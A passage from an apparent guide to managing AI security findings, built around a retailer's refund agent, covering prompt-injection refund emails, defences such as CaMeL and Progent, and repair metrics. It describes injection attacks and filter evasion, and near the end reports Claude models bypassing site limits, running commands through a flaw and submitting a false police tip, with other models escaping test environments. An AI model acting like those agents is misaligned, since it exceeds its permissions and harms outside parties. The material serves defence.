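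The directive also leaves out what the affected system does for the organisation, which SSVC includes. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends combining evidence of exploitation and exposure with business impact. For an agent, business impact may be the most important factor. Even partial control of the refund agent could let an attacker pay out a lot of money in a night.

### One rule for all three findings

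CISA's questions need only modest changes to cover findings without a CVE. The retailer can replace the KEV catalogue with any reliable evidence of harm, including its own logs. It can ask whether the harm can recur instead of whether an attack can be automated, so the question also applies when there is no attacker. It can also measure the possible damage in money as well as in control of a computer.

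The money question needs a limit, and someone responsible for the budget should set it in advance. If the retailer's finance director chooses €10,000 in a week, the answers for the three findings are as follows.

| Question | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: could someone outside the company trigger it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm: has it already done damage, here or elsewhere? | No known case | Yes | Yes |
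| Repetition: could it happen many times before staff stopped it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size: could it give someone total control of a system, or cost more than €10,000 in a week? | Yes, control of the server | Yes, about €17,000 | No, about €3,000 |
| Deadline | 3 days | 3 days | 14 days |

The team reads the deadline from a short list and stops at the first line that fits:

- 3 days if the answer on size is yes, and either the harm has already happened or both reach and repetition are yes.
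- 14 days if the harm has already happened, or if any two answers are yes.
- 60 days if one answer is yes.
- The next planned upgrade if every answer is no.

These lines roughly follow CISA's deadlines, but they are a starting point and not a tested standard. A company with a small security team might have to use longer periods, but it should still keep the order.

The deadline is for stopping the harm, or reducing it to a level that a named person accepts, not for finding the cause or installing a patch. The retailer can therefore meet the deadline for Finding 2 without repairing the model.

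The test results help estimate the size of the loss. If 400 customers each try the refund email once on a €60 order, and the best wording works 70% of the time, the retailer loses €16,800. Using the 4% average across all 30 wordings would give an estimate of only €960 and a deadline of 14 days. The higher rate is the right one here, provided the repeat tests confirm it, because people who share a trick online will share the version that works.

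For Finding 3, suppose the agent approves about 50 late refunds a week at €60 each, for a loss of €3,000 a week. Honest customers have no reason to increase that number. But if people learned from a forum post that the agent was approving late refunds, the possible loss could pass €10,000 and the deadline would shorten to three days. The team should therefore review the answers whenever the facts change, as CISA does with its own deadlines.

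Safeguards also change the answers. If staff had to approve refunds, the refund email could no longer cost €10,000 in a week and probably couldn't succeed many times unnoticed. The deadline for Finding 2 would become 14 days, because the harm has already happened once. The lower cost is enough to change the deadline by itself. Counting the approval under repetition as well makes no further difference, so double counting distorts the result less here than in AIVSS.

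Money is a poor measure of severity for findings on the safety or policy route. For example, if the agent refused valid refunds more often to customers who write in poor English, it might cost the retailer almost nothing. The legal or policy staff should set their own test of severity for these findings, such as a likely breach of the law or serious harm to a person.

Findings 1 and 2 share a deadline. At this retailer, the developers can upgrade the library while the payments team restricts the refund tool. If the same people had to do both jobs, they should upgrade the library first, because an intruder with control of the server could read customers' orders as well as issue refunds.

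Some ranking is also unnecessary. At the CVE Program's forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. The payments team could add a date check to the refund tool, a small piece of ordinary code, in less time than it would take to discuss the difference between scores of 6.9 and 7.4. The check would block the late refunds in Finding 3 well before the 14 days were up.

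## How to fix a finding, and what to do when no patch exists

The date check would stop the late refunds without changing the model. Many repairs to AI systems work this way, because a company that rents a model can change the code, permissions and procedures around it but not the model itself. Before the retailer marks a finding as fixed, it needs to know whether the repair has removed the flaw, limited the damage or only made an attack less likely to work.

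### Nine repairs, from a patch to a shutdown

The times below are rough estimates for a company like the retailer, and they leave out retesting.

| Repair | Who can do it | How fast | What it may break | What it does to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a library | Developers, once the maintainers release a new version | Hours to days | Functions that relied on the old version | Removes it |
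| Change configuration | Operations staff | Minutes to hours | Legitimate connections | Removes it if the setting was the flaw, otherwise limits who can reach it |
| Cut the agent's permissions | The teams that run its tools and accounts | Hours to days | Tasks that need the access | Limits the damage |
| Require human approval | The team that runs the tool | Hours to days | Speed, and other work that staff could be doing | Lowers the likelihood |
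| Separate trusted from untrusted text | Developers | Weeks to months | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads | Blocks some attacks, but leaves the model's weakness |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developers or a security vendor | Days | Honest messages that resemble attacks | Lowers the likelihood |
| Edit the prompt | The support team | Minutes | Other behaviour that the prompt controls | Lowers the likelihood |
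| Retrain or replace the model | The provider can retrain it, and the retailer can switch | Days to switch, months to retrain | Anything the team tuned to the old model | Usually lowers the likelihood |
| Withdraw the feature | The manager responsible for the service | Minutes | The service itself | Removes the exposure |

A patch is the best repair for a flaw in code, and many flaws that involve a model are in code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers cases in which a model's output reaches sensitive code, for example by supplying the arguments for a privileged tool. For each flaw, the researchers identified an affected version, a patched version and the code change between them. They replayed the same attack text each time so that the model's randomness couldn't affect the result. This tests the code fairly, but it doesn't show how often a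 real model would produce the dangerous output.

Cutting permissions works even against attacks nobody has thought of. If the agent can't call a tool, no email can make it do so. The retailer's agent can currently read every order, and the IT department could limit it to the orders of the customer whose email it is handling. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same limit for a furniture retailer's chatbot.

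Approval is harder to get right. Suppose the agent proposes 40 refunds a day and an employee spends a minute checking each one. The retailer can spare 40 minutes a day, and approval would also lower the finding's AIVSS score. But if nearly every proposal is fine, the employee may stop reading them closely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) add in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an attacker can target the approver's judgement too. The approval screen should therefore show the delivery date from the order database, because the agent's summary might repeat the customer's claim about a manager.

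Filters check incoming text for attacks or outgoing text for secrets. They stop some attacks, but their test results can mislead. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a prompt injection filter, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but 28% succeeded once the attacker could revise them after each attempt. EchoLeak also got past a filter. The refund email is even harder to filter, because an honest customer might also write "a manager has approved this" and would be blocked too.

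Editing the prompt is the fastest way to fix the model's behaviour, but one of the weakest. The support team could tell the model to ignore customers' claims about approvals, and the attack success rate might fall well below 4%. But the next email would reach the model through the same channel as that instruction, so an attacker with a different story might still succeed.

Switching off the refund tool would end the losses from Findings 2 and 3 within minutes. The agent could keep answering questions and pass refund requests to staff. The retailer should decide in advance who may switch the tool off at night or over a weekend, and check that the switch works.

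### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't transfer

Several of these repairs only reduce the risk, and the comparison with SQL injection explains why. The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The developer writes the database command in advance, with gaps for data, and the program fills the gaps with whatever a website visitor typed. The database then treats that text as data even if it looks like a command.

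A language model has no equivalent of those gaps. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, as David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter knows which text is the instruction, but nothing in the model enforces that distinction.

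The NCSC describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a confused-deputy flaw in conventional software, but David C argues that they can't fix it in a model and should instead reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. They should design systems for the worst case, in which the attacker can use the model's tools directly. The retailer would never let a stranger operate a refund tool that has no date check, so it shouldn't connect that tool to an agent that reads strangers' emails.

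David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can ask for a refund but can't approve one, so the agent should have the same limits while it reads the customer's email. If the remaining risk is too high for the business, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

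People don't always use a complete remedy when one exists. David C says SQL injection is now rare on websites, after a decade of break-ins led to better practice. But the chief executive of Edgescan, a penetration-testing company, says in the press release *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* that SQL injection is still the number one critical web vulnerability. Edgescan's customers may not be typical of the web. Even by David C's account, though, developers took many years to apply a known fix, and prompt injection doesn't have one.

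### Building the separation outside the model

The designers of some newer defences accept the NCSC's premise. Narisetty and colleagues point out that databases became safer because developers changed the structure of queries, after failing to recognise malicious ones reliably. If developers can't build that structure into a model, they can build it into the surrounding software. David C also recommends this, and refers readers to CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and to design patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

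CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. The first model sees only that request and writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries formatted and sends them to the manager's address. The second model formats the entries but can't use any tools. The interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before every tool call. An instruction that a stranger has planted in a calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email, but it can't add a step that sends the company's files elsewhere.

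Researchers have since tried this approach in harder settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents that delegate work to one another, using five models of varying strength. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions, on a small open model. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that work through a command line.

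| Test | Attack success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's original results, as Narisetty and colleagues report them | No successes among the attacks it was meant to stop | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84%, and about 2.8 times as much text for the model to process |
| CaMeL on each agent in a team (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | Completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models |
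| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | 4.2%, down from 25.8% | 27% of tasks completed under attack instead of 45%, and about 15 times as many calls to the model |
| Adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent (*INFUSE*) | No clear reduction | With Progent, completed tasks fell by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured |

Peters-Gill and colleagues' average attack success rate of 12.9% comes mostly from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had little to stop on the strongest models. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt might do better against GPT-5.5.

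Some evidence suggests that these designs hold up against such attackers. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack to get around Progent, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, their company builds agent-security tools on the same principle, and they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. Ma and colleagues, who work at universities, provide more independent support. In their tests, adapting the attacks helped against four of the five defences that had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, but not against Progent.

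Protecting each agent separately can still leave a gap between them. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, every attack that got past CaMeL did so because one agent copied the attacker's text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. The researchers closed the gap by passing such text between agents through a separate channel. No attack then succeeded, but the average task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

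The larger difficulty is that many jobs don't follow a plan made in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the usual test, require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, such as buying something from a site whose checkout page says to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or, like CaMeL, blocked too much legitimate work. Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose a similar problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of CaMeL's design for these agents kept at most 57% of the best models' performance.

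The *INFUSE* results are weaker evidence against the approach, because its researchers tested their own simplified versions and say the findings don't extend to every implementation. Still, the results suggest that a company installing such a defence in a new setting shouldn't expect the published level of protection.

A refund agent is a good candidate for this kind of design because it does the same few things for every customer. But copying CaMeL directly wouldn't fix Finding 2, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and here the user is the attacker. The retailer would have to treat the customer's email as untrusted and take trusted instructions only from its own refund policy.

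Two of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' six patterns fit this case. In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. The retailer's model could read the email and produce an order number and one of five request types, such as "refund" or "where is my parcel". Ordinary code would then look up the delivery date and decide. The customer's story about a manager wouldn't affect the decision, because the code has no field for it. In the context-minimisation pattern, the system removes the email before the model writes its reply, so the email can't influence the reply either. Unusual requests would go to staff, and the system would still need to check that the order belongs to the sender. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues justify these patterns by their structure and don't measure attack success rates, so the team would still need to run its own tests.

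### What developers report and how they respond

Most developers use simpler remedies. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a study for the software engineering conference ICSE, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined what people who work on open AI projects say about security. They trained a classifier to find discussions about security on Hugging Face and GitHub, which identified 312,868. They then read a sample of 753 and labelled the problems and solutions in each.

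| Part of the system | Times a problem appeared | Times a solution appeared |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The solutions in the first two rows are familiar. Developers upgraded vulnerable packages, ran software without administrator rights, and replaced pickle, a file format that can hide code in a model, with the safer safetensors format. For models, they mostly rewrote prompts or added filters. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers treat models as black boxes and work around their flaws.

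Working around a model can be the right choice. In one discussion, developers worried about images that an attacker had altered to deceive a model after resizing. The proposed solution was conventional input validation in the software.

The counts may make the situation look better than it is, because Nguyen and colleagues included suggestions as well as fixes that developers had carried out. They also defined security broadly. The most common problem was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability, which many security teams would send to someone else. They selected the projects in January 2025, before many companies had agents like the retailer's. Still, solutions were much scarcer for models and data than for ordinary software, as CSET's earlier work on partial fixes would suggest.

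### How often AI findings get fixed

The most direct figures on repair come from penetration-testing companies, which also sell the tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests by one such company, Cobalt. Organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. A typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings.

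The gap between 38% and 86% probably overstates the difference, because the 38% figure pools findings from many organisations while the 86% figure describes a typical one. The pooled figure for all findings is 52%, but it includes less serious flaws that teams may have chosen not to fix.

AI findings that get fixed don't seem to take longer to fix than other findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* reports that Cobalt's mean time to resolve AI findings rose from 19 days to 36 in a year. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* says the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all kinds. These times presumably exclude unresolved findings, so the rise to 36 days may be good news. Cobalt thinks it happened because teams have moved on to harder flaws.

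Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) attributes the low repair rate to a shortage of staff who understand both security and AI, immature security processes in new projects, and flaws that only the model's supplier can fix. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer mainly blames flaws inside models, which security staff often can't repair directly. This fits the shortage of model solutions that Nguyen and colleagues found. The officer recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells.

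Slow repair is common in ordinary software too. Edgescan reports that 37% of vulnerabilities in large enterprises were still unfixed after a year. There are also figures from outside the testing industry, though they don't cover flaws in AI systems. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding vulnerabilities, reports that Google's Chrome team fixed outsiders' reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, slightly faster than in earlier years. But by November 2026, developers had fixed only 506 (24%) of the 2,118 flaws reported in bulk through a programme called Patch the Planet.

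A finding can be open because nobody has had time to install a fix or because no fix exists. A manager needs to respond differently in each case, but a ticket marked "open" doesn't show which applies.

### Who owns a flaw in a supplier's model

Every finding should have an owner on the retailer's staff, even if its cause is in the provider's model. The provider is responsible for the model, but the retailer chose to connect it to a tool that pays out money. The owner should be someone who can change or switch off the component that does the damage. The head of the payments team therefore owns both refund findings, and the lead developer owns the library finding.

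Work on the cause can have a separate ticket. For Finding 3, the support team would send the provider the names of the two model versions, a few test emails with customers' personal details removed, and each version's results in the late-refund test. It should ask whether the provider intended the change, whether a correction is likely, and how long the old version will remain available. The internal deadline stays the same even if the provider replies that the model is working as intended or doesn't reply.

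While the team waits for a fix, the finding's owner chooses an interim safeguard. The best choice is usually the quickest one that directly limits the damage. For an agent that spends money, that could mean requiring human approval, capping payments or switching off the payment tool. For an agent that might leak data, it could mean removing access to the most sensitive records or blocking contact with outside addresses. A prompt edit can accompany any of these, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard when a single successful attack would be serious.

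Some of this is easier to arrange before anything goes wrong. The retailer can ask the provider for a named security contact, notice before it retires a model version, and a period when the old and new versions are both available for testing. A small customer probably can't negotiate special terms, but it can compare providers' standard terms before choosing one.

### Six states instead of two

"Open" and "closed" work well when a patch ends the problem. For AI systems, the retailer could use six states.

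| State | Meaning | What the ticket must record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The harm can happen and nothing limits it yet | The owner and the deadline |
| Contained | A temporary safeguard stops or limits the harm | The safeguard, and the date for a lasting repair |
| Fixed | The cause is gone and the retest has confirmed it | The version that contains the repair |
| Mitigated | The cause remains, but a lasting safeguard stops the harm and the system has passed the closure test | The safeguard, and how often the model still misbehaves behind it |
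| Accepted | Some harm can still happen, and a named person has agreed to that for a limited time | The person, the largest acceptable loss and the expiry date |
| Withdrawn | The feature is off | Who may switch it on again, and after which tests |

A finding meets its deadline when it reaches any state except Confirmed, but a Contained finding counts only if its safeguard reduces the harm to an accepted level. The difference between Fixed and Mitigated matters later, because a developer might remove the date check next year if it looks redundant. Unlike a ticket marked "closed", a ticket marked Mitigated records that the check is the only thing preventing the refunds, and the team can add a code comment that points to the ticket.

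The list has no "waiting for supplier" state, because that state would hide whether the retailer is still losing money. The team can record the supplier's progress as a note on the ticket.

### Accepting a risk until a set date

Suppose that during the closure test for Finding 2, a tester can't get past the date check but does get the agent to refund a recent order that the customer hasn't returned. This is a different harm, so the team opens a linked ticket. The obvious repair is to make the refund tool check that the warehouse has received the goods, but the warehouse's system can't share that information until a software upgrade in July.

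The payments team can limit the loss in the meantime. The agent normally pays about 40 refunds a day at €60 each, or €2,400. The team sets a cap of €3,000 a day, and once payments reach it, the tool stops until a member of staff has reviewed the payments. A sudden attack could then cost at most €3,000 before somebody noticed. A patient attacker who kept the total just below the cap could take about €600 a day, or €4,200 a week. Both amounts are below the finance director's limit of €10,000 in a week. The manual check is essential because if the tool resumed payments automatically each morning, a week of attacks could cost €21,000.

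The finance director can accept this risk, because any loss would come out of the company's budget. The security team supplies the evidence but shouldn't sign. The record needs to say, in words the director would use:

- what can still happen, which is that some customers may get refunds for goods they keep
- the largest likely loss, and the safeguards that the estimate depends on
- the expiry date, here 30 July, which is 90 days after the director signs on 1 May
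- the events that end the acceptance early, such as losses of more than €1,000 in a week, a new model version or a new tool for the agent

On 30 July the ticket goes back to Confirmed unless the repair is in place or the director signs again. The 90 days match Open Security Architecture's limit for exceptions. In conventional patching, the reviewer mainly asks when the patch will arrive. For a weakness in the model that nobody expects to fix, the reviewer should instead ask whether the safeguards still work, whether attacks have changed, and whether the agent still saves enough money to justify the risk. Some risks will pass this review many times, but each renewal should be based on new test results.

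A finance director can't accept every kind of risk. If a flaw might expose customers' addresses or break the law, the loss falls partly on people outside the company, so legal or privacy staff should decide. For some flaws, the only proper response is to withdraw the feature.

### The three findings resolved

For Finding 1, operations staff first restrict the agent's server so that it accepts connections only from the company's mail system. The developers then install the corrected orchestration library on the test copy. A new version could change how the agent handles emails, so they run the refund attacks and the honest emails as well as the usual software tests. They upgrade the real server on the second day, restart it and scan it again. They also search the logs for refunds that don't match any customer's email, which could mean an intruder had used the tool directly. They find none,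 and the finding is marked Fixed.

The payments team contains Finding 2 on the first day by requiring staff to approve every refund. By the third day it has added the date check. Managers sometimes approve late refunds for good reasons, which the check would block, so the team lets them record an approval in the staff system, where the refund tool looks for it. A customer can still write that a manager approved the refund, but can't create the record. After the system passes the closure test and the daily cap is in place, the team stops requiring staff to approve every refund. It moves the ticket to Mitigated and notes that the agent still requests the forbidden refund in 4% of attempts. The developers plan to rebuild the agent later so that the model produces only an order number and a request type.

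The approval step also contains Finding 3, because the approver can see the delivery date, and the date check then stops the late payments permanently. But the retest shows that the agent now sometimes tells a customer the money is on its way when the tool has refused to pay, so the developers make the reply depend on the tool's result. The provider answers that it intended the new model to be more accommodating and will retire the old version in September. The support team keeps the new version, because going back would mean repeating the work in the autumn, and rewrites the refund instructions in the prompt. In another 300 test emails, the agent proposes fewer late payments and still none goes through. Finding 3 is also Mitigated, and the support team adds those emails to the tests it will run on the provider's next version.

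## How the programme is run, measured and improved

Resolving the retailer's three findings took work from developers, operations staff, the payments and support teams, the finance director and the model's provider. The security team could not have made most of the changes itself. Everyone involved will resolve the next finding faster if they have agreed beforehand who does what.

| Who | What they do | What they shouldn't decide alone |
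|---|---|---|
| Application security | Keep the register, check that findings are real, run attack tests, set deadlines | Whether the business accepts a risk |
| Machine-learning team | Record model versions and prompts, maintain the test copy, retest after changes | Whether their own repair works |
| Product owner (the manager responsible for the service) | Give every finding an owner, find money for repairs, withdraw a feature if necessary | Whether to extend a deadline |
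| Safety, legal or policy staff | Judge harmful content and unfair treatment, decide on risks to people outside the company | What caused the problem |
| Suppliers | Announce changes and known flaws, investigate causes in their own products | How urgent the finding is for the customer |

The retailer rents its model and has no machine-learning team, so the developers who built the agent take that role. In a small company one person may fill two of these roles, but whoever built a safeguard shouldn't also declare that it works.

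Decisions to reject a report are also worth reviewing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) as false alarms. The flawed environments stayed in use longer as a result, and the company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The retailer can start by recording who rejects each report and why.

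### One register for three routes

Findings from the security, safety and reliability routes go into one register, which covers every AI system the retailer runs. On 1 May, its five entries for the support agent might look like this.

| Finding | Route | Owner | State | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: library flaw | Security | Lead developer | Fixed | Next change to the library |
| 2: refund email | Security | Head of payments | Mitigated | Next change to the model, prompt or refund tool |
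| 3: late refunds | Reliability | Head of payments | Mitigated | Next change to the model, prompt or refund tool |
| 4: refunds for goods not returned | Security | Head of payments | Accepted | 30 July |
| 5: valid refunds refused to customers who write in poor English | Safety or policy | Head of support | Confirmed | 14 May |

Finding 4 is the linked ticket from the closure test. Finding 5 is new and began with a complaint. The legal staff lead the work on it, but they need the developers to send the same valid requests in good and poor English and compare the results.

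Three of these five findings involve the refund tool. A developer who plans to change the tool can search for it and see all three, however they reached the register. The register can be shared while the working attack emails and customers' personal details are kept in attachments that only a few people can open.

### An order of work

An organisation with an application security programme already has scanners, a ticket system and people who triage findings. It can extend the programme to AI systems in seven steps.

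| Step | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner for each known AI system, and someone who can switch it off | Somebody can stop the damage on a Sunday |
| 2. Search for AI systems that nobody has listed, and record which ones combine outsiders' text with powerful tools | A short list of systems to deal with first |
| 3. Run the existing scans and access-control tests on the short list | Findings like the library flaw, and accounts with too much access |
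| 4. Cut permissions and put limits in ordinary code | A known maximum loss for each system |
| 5. Open the three routes into the existing ticket system | One register, with few new tools to buy |
| 6. Build a repeatable test for the worst harm each system could do | A measured failure rate to compare with later ones |
| 7. Connect changes to retests, and report the measures each month | Early warning when a model or prompt gets worse |

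A payment cap takes only days, so it is better to add one before building the attack tests in step 6. A good test may take weeks to build, and the agent could still pay anyone in the meantime. Many teams will want to start with the tests anyway, because they are the most novel part and produce striking results. A company of the retailer's size could probably finish the first four steps for its most dangerous systems in a month.

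### Which measures still work

Managers usually see four figures from a vulnerability programme: inventory coverage, time to fix, overdue findings and recurrence. All four can be useful for AI systems, but time to fix needs the most change.

Inventory coverage means the same for AI systems as for other applications, but the usual calculation overstates it. Dividing the systems scanned by the systems listed leaves out any system that nobody listed. Suppose the retailer's inventory lists 16 AI systems. An analyst searches the network logs without looking at the inventory and finds ten, eight of which are listed. The inventory therefore covers roughly 80% of the retailer's AI systems, and the true total is about 16 ÷ 0.8, or 20. This estimate assumes that listed systems are no easier to find in the logs than unlisted ones. They probably are easier to find, so the real coverage is likely to be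 lower.

Time to fix misleads when a repair only makes an attack less likely. Suppose the support team had edited the prompt on the first day, and the success rate of the best refund email had fallen from 70% to 20%. If the team had then closed the ticket, the dashboard would have shown a fix in one day. The date check took three days, so it would have looked worse, although it stops the late payments altogether. The team can compare the two repairs by estimating the loss that remains:

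Residual loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

At 400 attempts a month on €60 orders, the prompt edit leaves a monthly loss of €4,800. The date check allowed no payments in about 300 test attempts, which gives upper bounds of about 1% on its failure rate and €240 on the monthly loss. These bounds apply only to emails like the ones in the test.

Time to fix also starts too late, because the count begins when someone reports the problem. For Finding 3, the first late refund was on 21 March. Suppose staff noticed on 14 April, when they saw the monthly totals, and began approving refunds by hand on 20 April. A conventional report would show six days. Customers had in fact been receiving late refunds for 30 days, at a cost of nearly €13,000, and four fifths of that loss came before anyone knew. The better measure is

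Exposure time = date of containment − date of first harm

and the team should report the unnoticed part separately, because faster repairs can't shorten it. Averages need care too. A mean time to fix leaves out every finding that is still open, so a team can improve its figure by leaving the hardest ones alone.

The number of overdue findings is still a useful measure because the retailer's deadlines are for stopping the harm, not for installing a patch. But even after a finding has met its deadline, a new model version or an edited prompt can weaken the safeguard. The team should therefore also count stale safeguards, meaning Mitigated findings that nobody has retested since the last relevant change.

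It is easy to tell whether the library flaw has come back, but a single failure in a model's behaviour may be chance. If the retailer has accepted a 1% failure rate, it should expect about three failures in every 300 attempts and shouldn't reopen the finding each time. Seven or more failures in 300 attempts would happen only about 3% of the time if the rate were still 1%, so seven is a reasonable threshold for reopening the finding. This rule suits rude replies or wrong answers, but where the safeguard is a date check in code, a single late payment should reopen the finding.

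The table shows these measures for April. Unless a row names a finding, its counts cover all the retailer's AI systems, so they include many findings besides the support agent's five. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Formula | April |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Systems in an independent search that were already listed ÷ all systems the search found | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Complete records | Systems with every required field filled in ÷ estimated total | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
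| Exposure time, Finding 3 | Date of containment − date of first harm | 30 days, 24 of them unnoticed |
| Residual loss, Finding 2 | Attempts × success rate × loss per success | At most about €240 a month |
| Overdue findings | Confirmed findings past their deadline ÷ all Confirmed findings | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Stale safeguards | Mitigated findings not retested since a relevant change ÷ all Mitigated findings | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |
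| Recurrence | Findings whose harm returned ÷ findings that were Fixed or Mitigated on 1 April | 1 ÷ 12 = 8% |

A manager reading this would probably ask first about the two stale safeguards, since the harm they guard against may have returned without anyone noticing. The total number of findings is a poor target, at least in the first year. It rises when a team starts looking properly, and a manager who rewards a low number will get fewer reports.

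### What Anthropic found on real websites

Companies with far more resources than the retailer also struggle with slow detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

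The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders and suggested that the sender might have information. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

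Anthropic discovered an AI model's false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip because their site had flagged it as spam and it never reached investigators, but they still called the delay unacceptable.

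A gap in monitoring that Anthropic had already described in August is probably part of the explanation. The company's security work that year had concentrated on other uses of its models, and it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests had run. Anthropic started a review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.

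That review shows how hard it is to search for incidents without a complete inventory. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found no further case as serious as the first four, but it evidently didn't identify every milder one, since Anthropic found the Philadelphia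 tip nearly three weeks after publishing the result.

After finding the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An earlier cutoff had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. Search Engine Journal reports that the company has dropped some public tests, restricted Claude's web tools and added detection measures for most tests and internal agent use. When Anthropic tried these measures on the reported cases, they blocked every one. This check is necessary but, like testing a filter against known attacks, it doesn't show whether the measures would block a different kind of case.

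### Returning an incident to the programme

After each incident, the team should update the inventory, the tests and the design rules, or record why it left any of them unchanged. Anthropic's experience suggests what to look for in each.

The inventory should include test environments and whether they can reach the internet. The retailer's test copy of the support agent reads invented emails and moves no money, but if it can reach the real mail system, a tester could send 300 strange replies to real customers. Each entry should also show where the logs are and who reviews them.

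The original case should become a permanent test, along with variations of it. The retailer already does this with its refund emails. Anthropic's changes after the July incidents add a control that operates while the agent runs. A program called a classifier sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. It blocks a suspicious action before the tool carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. A company that only reads logs afterwards can detect harm sooner, but it can't prevent the first harm.

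Design rules have the widest effect, because they apply to systems that nobody has built yet. In August, Anthropic asked outside testers of its less restricted models to confirm that a task is possible before giving it to an agent, since agents facing an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. Testers should also word limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment. In the July incidents, the models had read a false statement that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. The false tip suggests also listing the actions an agent may take, because a list of forbidden actions will always leave something out. In that case, the list left out submitting forms.

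The retailer draws its own rule from findings 2 and 3: no agent that reads outsiders' text may move money unless ordinary code checks the payment. If the marketing team wanted an agent to hand out discount codes next year, the developers would know the rule before any customer used the agent.

### When the law requires a report

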